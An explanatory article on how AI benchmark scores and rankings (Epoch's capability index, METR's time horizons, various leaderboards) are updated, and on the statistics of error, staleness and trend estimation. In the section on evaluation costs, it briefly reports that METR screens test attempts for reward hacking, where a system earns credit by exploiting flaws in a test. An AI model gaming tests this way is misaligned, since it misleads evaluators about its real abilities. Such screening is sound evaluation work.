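# How often to re-score AI systems, and what repeated scoring shows about the pace of progress

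## What is being scored, and what counts as an update

Several organisations test what artificial intelligence systems can do and publish the results as scores or rankings. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on text that answer questions, write code and, when given tools, carry out longer jobs on a computer. The organisations revise their published results when a developer releases a stronger system, a tester finds wrong answers in the answer key, or a statistician corrects a formula. Re-scoring means any such revision. People use the scores to choose products, plan research and watch for dangerous abilities, so it matters to them how often the scores change and whether those changes reflect changes in the systems.

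### Benchmarks and saturation

The basic tool for comparing AI systems is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs, is one of the harder ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original mathematics problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the most difficult group. A system may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. A capability score is a number that summarises how well a system performs on a set of tests. On FrontierMath, it is the share of problems solved.

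The share of problems a system solves is a rough measurement when there are only a few dozen problems. If a system scores s on n problems, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about √(s(1 − s)/n). Epoch keeps 41 of the Tier 4 problems private and scores systems on those. A system that solves half of them has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its score on an endless supply of similar problems would plausibly be between 35% and 65% (the 95% uncertainty interval).

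Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions: the top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be approaching the benchmark's observed ceiling. It calls clustering at a low score stagnation, since a new type of system may separate the scores again. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had a value of 0.7 or higher.

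That count depends on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use √n instead of n, the number of questions, in the standard error. They did this because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise look far more precise than the rest. If the best system scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 1,000 questions, the index is 0.93 with √n, which they class as very high saturation, but 0.09 with n, which they class as low. Across their 60 benchmarks, both versions gave nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Their work is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated, but weaker evidence that half of them are saturated.

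Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. Following AI for longer requires a scale that outlasts its benchmarks, and most of the discussion now focuses on two such scales.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale, which it estimates jointly from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 59 of them, with scores for 264 systems. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

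expected performance = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Each system has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point.

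Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A system at ECI 150 is 4.6 points above both, so the formula gives it a score of σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. In the table below, the values for ECI 140 and 150 are Epoch's, and those for 165 and 170 follow from the same formula.

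| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Between capability scores of 140 and 150, ARC-AGI distinguishes systems much better than WeirdML does, because the expected score rises 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Between 165 and 170, it rises about one point on ARC-AGI and five on WeirdML. Chance variation also shrinks near the top of the curve, but more slowly than the differences between systems, so a steep benchmark quickly becomes less useful for distinguishing systems once they have passed its steep range. Epoch AI notes the same weakness near both 0% and 100%. Testing a very strong system on an easy benchmark therefore adds a data point but almost no information about the system's capability.

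Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together because each estimate depends on the others. For example, a benchmark counts as hard if capable systems do badly on it, but judging which systems are capable requires knowing which benchmarks are hard. Systems that have taken several of the same benchmarks link the estimates. Epoch leaves out any system with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, and it does not use release dates or computing power in the fit. The fitting method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. Epoch publishes the average of that range as the ECI, with a 90% interval around it.

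Benchmark results alone cannot settle the units of such a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, explains why. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes leaves the product of each slope and difference unchanged. Neither change affects any predicted score, so someone has to fix two points by hand. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These two systems therefore have no interval, and any other system's interval describes its position relative to them. The scale also has no natural zero, so 150 is not "15% more capable" than 130. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes single values as meaningless in isolation, though a ten-point step should in theory be equally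 impressive anywhere on the scale.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each system a single number is a simplification. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A system's ECI therefore depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes, and adding a batch of new coding benchmarks would tend to favour developers who concentrate on code.

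### The 50% time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without supervision, measured a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks ranging from a three-second multiple-choice question about which file is a shell script to an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time.

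Each system attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If success rate is plotted against task length, the curve falls from left to right and crosses 50% at task length h. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

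A system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fifth as long. This ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On a ten-hour task, five times the 50% horizon, the system's chance of success is 20%. The results are symmetric because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor, here about 1.8, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

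METR (2026) stresses that the figure is not how long a system can work independently, since AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Nor does it mean that a system has an even chance of succeeding on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic marking, and the people METR timed were new to each one, so "two hours" means two hours for a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

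The horizon also has its own form of saturation, which can produce odd results. METR altered the record of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real record, a few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little constrained the curve at the long end. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

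METR's time horizons are one of the 59 inputs to the ECI, so a small part of any agreement between the two measures comes from this overlap.

### Ranks, gaps and the frontier

Ranking systems by either set of scores discards the distances between them. In an early set of Epoch AI's ECI figures, based on 39 benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.24. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini, both at high reasoning effort, scored 144.25 and 144.11. The first gap is nearly four points and the second is 0.14, but a ranking doesn't show that difference. When a gap is very small, even the order can be wrong. GPT-5 had a slightly lower ECI at high reasoning effort than at medium, 149.63 against 150.00, although it did better at high effort on both mathematics benchmarks that Epoch published alongside the ECI figures.

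A ranking can still be informative when the systems' intervals overlap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The intervals overlap from 170 to 480 minutes, but most of their width comes from the choice of tasks, and both systems faced the same tasks. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a set that happens to contain easy tasks raises every system's horizon together. It is therefore less uncertain which system is better than the overlap suggests.

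The frontier is the highest score that any released system has reached by a given date. The lead has changed hands at very uneven intervals. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Staleness is the error that comes from relying on an outdated score or ranking. A list revised once a year would have named the right leader for most of GPT-4's time at the top, but the wrong one for most of any year since.

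### Additions, refits and test changes

Published scores change in three ways, and each brings its own kind of error.

An addition is an update that scores a new system without changing the method. On 10 April 2026, for example, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its page. The horizons of older systems did not change, because METR fits h and β separately for each system. An addition can therefore raise the frontier but cannot lower it. Any error in an addition affects only the new system's score, and comes from luck in the tasks and attempts or from a poor choice of the surrounding software that gives the model its tools.

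A refit recalculates every system's score from enlarged or corrected data, or with a corrected calculation. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The old version penalized large values of β, which made all the curves a little too shallow and so lengthened the horizons of strong systems. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less, although no system had attempted any new tasks. Errors in the statistical model, like this one, tend to shift many scores in the same direction. The choice of curve can also shift scores without any mistake. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

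A test change adds, removes or replaces the tasks behind the scores. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released the second version of FrontierMath after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original set. A system could gain points from that revision without improving, because an answer once marked wrong now counts as right. A more serious problem is that the old and new scores measure slightly different things. When METR enlarged its own set from 170 tasks to 228, it judged the improvement worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". To see how much such a change matters, a reader needs the earlier vintage (the set of scores as published on a given date), and the same systems must appear in both vintages.

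The ECI combines all three kinds of update. Because Epoch fits everything jointly, adding one system is also a refit, and older scores may shift slightly even if nobody has tested those systems again. Epoch also changes how individual benchmarks count. It rescales scores from the first version of FrontierMath to allow for errors in that version, and drops them for any system that has also been tested on the second. In July 2026 it added seven more benchmarks to the index at once. Differences between ECI tables from different months may therefore reflect better systems, changed calculations or different tasks, and the tables alone do not show how much each contributed.

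## How often rankings are updated now, and what an update costs

Most organisations that publish AI scores update them when a developer releases a new system. A few update on a fixed schedule instead, and one recent proposal would have banks re-test only when public evidence has changed by a set amount. Staff time and money limit how closely an organisation can follow any of these rules.

### Updating on each release

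METR tries to score notable releases but does not promise to cover them all. Its public log lists 15 additions between 6 March 2025 and 8 May 2026, plus the March 2026 correction. The additions came 31 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from 1 to 72 days.

The delay between a particular system's release and its score varies even more. The table compares release dates with the dates in METR's log. Several of the 2025 release dates come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page about METR's results.

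| System | Released | Score added | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
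| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so it must have begun testing the systems with lags of zero and one day before their release. The longest lags are probably due to a queue, since METR gives priority to systems whose scores will feed into an assessment of risks from autonomous AI. As a result, systems do not enter the ranking in order of release. Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Claude Opus 4.5, but its score appeared 46 days after Opus's. Some systems have no score. After the May 2026 addition, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without time horizons.

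A ranking can be out of date within a day, even after two updates in quick succession. METR added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026 and GPT-5.2 the next day. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR later estimated at about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. For the 15 days after that release, METR's page showed an outdated frontier.

By then, readers also learned less from each added system. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) pointed out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the task set was nearly saturated. METR needed harder tasks, and adding systems more often could not have fixed this. On 20 November 2026, more than six months after METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a wider set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant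 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and as taking people far longer than the old ones.

METR first published its time horizons in March 2025 and enlarged the task set about ten months later, in January 2026. It has added models about once a month.

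Epoch AI can add a new system to the Epoch Capabilities Index without running every test itself, because it also uses scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. The main constraint is that a system needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. This rule keeps one or two lucky results from determining a system's place, but it delays a new system's ranking until enough scores in that range exist. The delay can be longer for the strongest systems, because they score above 90% on many older benchmarks, and those scores do not count towards the four.

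A prominent release can be scored within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and by early December *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two systems on the index. Epoch AI puts leading releases from the main AI companies first in its own testing, so less prominent systems may take longer to be scored.

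Early scores are sometimes based on the developer's figures, which may be selective or come from different test settings. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes such differences to test settings, though developers often omit the details needed to tell which setting mattered. An index that accepts developers' figures on the first day will update sooner, but some of its later changes will be corrections to those figures.

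### What one more score costs

Running the tests is only part of the work in a METR evaluation. Staff first connect the model to software that gives it tools. An unreleased model needs access controls, and its interface may have faults to fix. For a model with downloadable weights, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because many of the tasks are private. Staff then try the model on a small development set, choose the surrounding software that suits it, and remove failures unrelated to its ability.

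METR starts the main test only after that, with six independent attempts at each task, or about 1,000 attempts. These could finish in about a day, but in practice the computing infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some attempts. Afterwards, METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking, where a system gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Several people review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores. Staff also check that the system had a large enough budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. More computing power would shorten only the middle of this process, when the system is attempting the tasks.

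Open-ended tasks add more human work. One of METR's November 2026 tasks asked systems to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Researchers must spend time scoring every new system that attempts such a task, whereas a program can mark another thousand coding attempts at little cost.

Computing costs depend on both the system and its settings. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 language models in 82 configurations on grammar and translation across 30 languages. A full run of the grammar test cost between about $0.02 and $240. The most expensive configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with adaptive reasoning, scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.19 for around $0.23 at its minimal reasoning setting. At its default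 setting, it scored 0.30 and cost about $21, because it wrote roughly 790 times as much output. The choice of settings can therefore affect the budget more than the number of systems, and a publisher that wants to show each system at its best has to pay to test several settings.

Using a smaller test is one way to add models to a leaderboard more often. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has 1,670 items, and a full run takes three answers to each. Repeating that for every new model costs too much, so the leaderboard uses 500 items spread evenly over 17 areas of law. For 13 models, scores on the smaller set stayed within 0.07 points of scores on the full one. Both scores came from the same marked answers, so the comparison shows that the 500 items represent the full set well for those models, but not how much a score would change if a model answered the questions again.

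A company choosing a model may do its most expensive work before it runs any test. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia lists supplier approval, security assessment and data-handling agreements among the steps a bank must finish before it can run its own tests on a model. He therefore narrows the field first, using public results that, as of June 2026, cover 288 models and 452 benchmarks. This is much cheaper than testing every model, but it depends on how quickly others publish results, so a model released less than about two weeks before the data were refreshed may be missing.

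### Versions, and what to do with old scores

When a publisher repairs or replaces tasks, it has to decide what to do with its existing scores. Re-testing every system is the cleanest option but also the most expensive. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a cheaper procedure for tests of AI agents working on a computer. The publisher reuses old results where possible, regrades saved work where it can't, and runs a system again only when neither is enough.

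The choice depends on what changed in each task:

| Type of change | What changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Nothing that meaningfully affects scores | Reuse them |
| Minor | The program that checks the work | Regrade the saved work |
| Major | The environment in which the agent works, to a significant degree | Run the system again |

Suppose 20 systems have each made five attempts at 100 tasks, for 10,000 attempts. The maintainers then correct the checking program for ten tasks and change the environment of four others. They need to regrade 1,000 attempts and rerun 400, but can reuse the other 8,600 results. Correcting an answer key would usually require only regrading, while correcting the wording of a problem would require new attempts because the systems answered a different question.

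Each leaderboard is tied to one version of the whole task set, and the set's version number reflects the largest change to any task in it. Readers can tell from the version number that two rankings used different tasks, but not how many tasks changed.

The procedure has practical limits. Regrading works only if the maintainers saved the agent's output and ran the checking program separately from the agent. Reusing old scores relies on the maintainers' judgement that a patch doesn't affect them. Rerunning an AI system is possible only if it still exists in the same form, and a company may have changed or withdrawn it. For this reason, *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), which describes a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, recommends recording the exact model version. It also recommends recording the version of each task. Terminal-Bench argues that its system makes weekly repairs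 feasible, but it does not report how much money the system has saved.

Burkert and colleagues take a simpler approach with M-GATE. They freeze each score under the versions in effect when they tested the model, and never remove a model from the leaderboard. Old scores then need no maintenance, and readers can still look them up years later. But two neighbouring scores may come from different versions. This matters particularly for M-GATE's translation test, where three language models act as judges and a new judge could be stricter than the one it replaced.

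Freezing scores is harder when they depend on comparisons between systems. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) measures how original a model's web designs are by comparing them with other models' designs for the same brief. Adding each new model to that comparison would change all the old originality scores, so the benchmark uses a fixed panel of 15 models. It later scored 18 more against the panel's designs, using the panel's averages and spreads to set the scale, and left the panel's scores unchanged. But it never compares the 18 added models with each other. If two of them produced nearly identical designs, neither would lose points, and this weakness grows as more models are added.

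Hudson instead recalculates every rating from scratch whenever the data change. His scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across all models, and ratings of established models typically move by less than 2 points between runs. This keeps all ratings on one current scale, but a model rated 60 in June may be rated 58 in September even though its test results haven't changed. Hudson warns users not to compare ratings from before and after a large addition of data.

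### Updating by the calendar

A calendar rule sets the date of the next revision in advance. LiveBench, a benchmark of mathematics, programming and reasoning, adds new problems every month, mainly so that developers cannot have trained their systems on them. A monthly schedule also means that no system should wait much more than a month to be ranked, provided the publisher can test everything released in between.

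Little direct evidence shows which interval is best. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest to deriving one from data in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, although they needed it for a different purpose. They simulated an AI market in which companies, investors, customers and a regulator all react to benchmark scores. Each round represents one month. Some benchmarks are private, meaning that their questions stay secret, and scores on all of them are published together every K rounds, so K = 3 means every three months.

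To choose K, Dave and colleagues measured how often real companies improve on their own best results. They used Epoch AI's archive for eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba. For each developer and benchmark, they listed the dates t₁ to tₙ on which the developer beat its own previous record, and took the average gap:

K_advance = (tₙ − t₁)/(n − 1)

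A developer that set records in January, March, July and October had gaps of two, four and three months between them, so its K_advance on that benchmark is three months. Rivals' records don't affect the figure.

The study used 20 of its initial 24 benchmarks. It excluded two versions of ARC-AGI and the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot because their frequent entries included minor model variants and resubmissions from the public. It also excluded LiveBench, whose questions keep changing. For three older benchmarks, it ignored results after the best scores had stopped improving. That left 93 combinations of developer and benchmark with at least two records each.

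Dave and colleagues grouped the benchmarks into seven areas, such as coding and mathematics. In each area, they took each developer's median, then the median across developers. The seven results ranged from 2.47 to 3.28 months, and they rounded these to K = 3. Medians varied more between individual developers, from 2.57 months for OpenAI to 2.88 for Anthropic, 3.58 for Google and 4.75 for Meta, although Meta had usable data on only nine of the benchmarks.

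These figures probably understate how long a developer takes to make a real improvement. Any increase counts as a record, however small, so a developer that submits many versions will set some records by luck. The calculation also excludes the time since a developer's latest record and any developer with fewer than two records on a benchmark.

Three months is a long time, however, for a ranking of all developers. If eight developers each beat their own record every three months and their releases are spread out, one of them does so about every 11 days. Only some of those records change the leader, but a quarterly ranking would combine several developers' releases into one update. K = 3 is a reasonable estimate of how long a single developer's best score stays current. Dave and colleagues chose it to make the simulation realistic, and did not weigh the error in a score against the drawbacks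 of waiting for it.

### Updating when a threshold is crossed

A fixed schedule takes the same effort whether or not anything has changed. Hudson suggests that a bank instead re-evaluate a model already in use when a difference in public scores exceeds a set threshold. The bank would recalculate the public ratings as new data arrived, which takes little effort, and run its own, more demanding tests only when the difference passed the threshold. He gives no number for the threshold and leaves it to each institution.

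His own figures suggest a lower limit for the threshold. Ratings often move by up to 2 points when the data change, so a threshold of 1 point would trigger re-evaluations because of recalculation alone. A threshold of 5 points, half a standard deviation, would rarely do so, but a bank would miss a steady rise of 4 points. A bank would also be safer measuring the gap between its model and the best alternative within a single set of ratings than tracking its model's rating over time, because that rating falls when stronger models enter the comparison.

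Dave and colleagues note that frontier companies have tied decisions about deploying a model to capability thresholds in their internal tests. Those decisions come after a model has been scored, whereas Hudson's threshold determines when to produce a new score.

Evaluators can also use a threshold to decide when to replace the tasks. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, the evaluator normally introduces a new benchmark every four months. It acts sooner if the top score on a current benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by less than 0.005 in each of three consecutive months. The next benchmark arrives two months later. This happened at least once in about two thirds of the simulated histories. The rule responds to a lack of progress at any score, so it would treat a benchmark stuck at 30% (stagnation, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms) the same as one stuck at 95%.

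*NitiBench+* instead plans to replace its test questions if they leak. It publishes 498 questions for developers to practise on, keeps 500 separate for the test, and will use the remaining 672 as replacements. A model that does far better on the published questions than on the test has probably trained on the published ones.

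## The statistics of updating: error, staleness and repeated looks

The schedules described so far mostly follow release dates and budgets. The error in each score and the speed at which the frontier rises also limit how often an update can provide new information.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has an ECI of 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, or about ±3.2 points. At that rate of progress, the frontier takes nearly three months to rise by 3.2 points.

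### Telling two scores apart

If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the score, so ±3.2 points implies a standard error of about 1.95. The difference between two scores contains the errors of both. When those errors are independent, their squares add:

standard error of the difference = √(1.95² + 1.95²) ≈ 2.76 points

Two scores are therefore statistically distinguishable at the 90% level if they differ by at least 1.645 × 2.76, or about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to four months of progress. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so one system could have had nearly twice the time horizon of another without a statistically distinguishable difference in their scores.

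A true difference of 4.5 points would pass this test only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or (1.645 + 0.84) × 2.76, which is about 6.9 points, and the frontier takes six months to rise that much.

The table applies the same arithmetic to two frontier systems released some time apart. A "clear rise" is a measured rise of more than 4.5 points.

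| Time between releases | Expected rise in ECI | Chance that the newer system scores lower | Chance of a clear rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.3 | 46% | 6% |
| One month | 1.2 | 34% | 11% |
| Three months | 3.5 | 10% | 35% |
| Six months | 7.0 | under 1% | 81% |
| One year | 14.0 | almost zero | over 99% |

If the frontier had not moved, 5% of comparisons would still show a clear rise. Comparisons of scores taken one week apart show one 6% of the time, so they provide almost no evidence of whether the frontier has moved.

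These figures assume independent errors, but ECI errors are partly shared. Ho and colleagues note that Epoch's own evaluations generally test many of the same models on the same benchmarks. As with METR's tasks, an error in a shared benchmark moves those models' scores together, so much of it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is 1.95 × √(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.5 would lower the two thresholds from 4.5 and 6.9 points to 3.2 and 4.9. At 0.8, they would fall to 2.0 and 3.1, which are less than two and three months of progress respectively.

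We can estimate ρ from the fit that produced the systems' intervals, but not from the separate intervals alone. The method that Epoch AI describes produces at least 4,000 plausible sets of values, each with a capability for every system. Subtracting one system's capability from another's within each set gives one plausible difference per set, and the middle 90% of these differences is an interval for the gap between the two systems that allows for shared errors. Publishing such intervals for the leading pairs would help readers more than narrower intervals for single systems.

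Some shared errors do not cancel. If the length of a "point" is wrong, the effect on a score grows with its distance from the two systems that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In Epoch's data, the interval is about ±1.1 for GPT-5.1 (149.63), ±2.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) and ±3.2 for Claude Fable 5. The intervals probably widen partly because hard benchmarks are scarce and partly because the scale itself is uncertain. If the scale above 150 were stretched by 10%, Claude Fable 5's lead of 12.5 points over GPT-5 would be about 1.1 points too large, but its lead over a close rival would hardly change. Errors also stop cancelling after a test change if the two scores come from different sets of benchmarks.

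### Measuring a rate of progress

A trend line uses many scores at once, so it can detect progress that no single pair of scores would show. Its slope is the estimated rate of progress. For scores with independent errors of standard error σ, taken at times t₁ to tₙ with average t̄, the standard error of the slope is:

σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

If the n scores are evenly spaced over T years, with one at each end, this becomes:

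(σ/T) × √(12(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)))

With σ = 1.95 and T = 1, the results are:

| Independent scores in one year | Standard error of the slope (points a year) | 90% range around a true rate of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 9.7 to 18.3 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 11.0 to 17.0 |
| 52 | 0.9 | 12.5 to 15.5 |

Taking thirteen times as many scores cuts the error to about a third. Scoring over a longer period reduces the error with fewer scores, because T divides the whole expression. Eight scores spread over two years give a standard error of 1.1 points a year, almost as low as with 52 scores in one year. But a two-year line gives the average rate over both years, so a recent change of pace has little effect on it.

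The word "independent" matters here. Suppose a publisher tests four new frontier systems in a year and runs each of them 13 times on the same benchmarks. It has 52 results but only four release dates. Repetition averages out the luck of individual runs but not the effect of the choice of benchmarks, which may suit one system better than another in all 13 runs. If run-to-run luck made up a quarter of the squared error, the standard error of the slope would fall from 2.6 to 2.3 points a year, not to 0.9. Re-running one old system every week for a year would be even less useful, because the system doesn't change and the line through its scores should be flat.

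Independent scores for a frontier trend need new frontier systems, and ideally new tests too. Developers limit the supply of the former. In Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026, 13 reasoning models had set a new record on release, one every 53 days on average:

| System | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Rise over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | |
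| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 1.96 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 |
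| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 |

Two of the twelve steps involve GPT-5, which has no interval. In nine of the other ten, the new record-holder's interval overlaps the old one's; the exception is the step from o1-mini to o1. A reader who checked each step for non-overlapping intervals would have found only one advance in 21 months. Yet the series rises by 26 points, and the difference between its first and last scores has a 90% interval of only about ±4 points if the errors are independent.

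The total gain is clear even though the individual steps are not, because errors in the middle scores cancel when the steps are added. If o3's score is one point too high, the step up to o3 is one point too large and the next step is one point too small. Only the errors in the scores of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the first and last systems, remain in the total. The fitted slope also uses the systems in between. Even if every system had an interval as wide as Claude Fable 5's, the slope's standard error over the 13 release dates would be about 1.1 points a year, which is small compared with a rate of 14.

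Checking whether intervals overlap is also a poor test of a single step. Two 90% intervals of ±3.2 stop overlapping when the scores are 6.4 points apart, but independent scores need to differ by only 4.5 points to be distinguishable at the 90% level. Independent errors often partly offset each other, so the half-widths should be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, whereas the overlap rule simply adds them. Requiring two 90% intervals not to overlap therefore amounts to a test at the 98% level.

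Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In Epoch's data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06 and the standard version of GPT-5.4 scores 156.49. Their intervals overlap between 154.63 and 155.05, but the gap of 3.43 points exceeds the 2.7 or so needed for a significant difference if the scores are independent. Shared errors would make the difference clearer still. Intervals that don't overlap are usually good evidence that two systems differ.

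### Why records tend to be too high

A record-holder is the system with the highest measured score, which can be partly due to luck. Suppose several systems are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 1.95 points. On average, the best score will exceed their true capability by 1.1 points among two systems, 2.0 among four and 3.0 among ten. The overstatement shrinks when one system is far ahead, because luck then has little effect on which system comes first.

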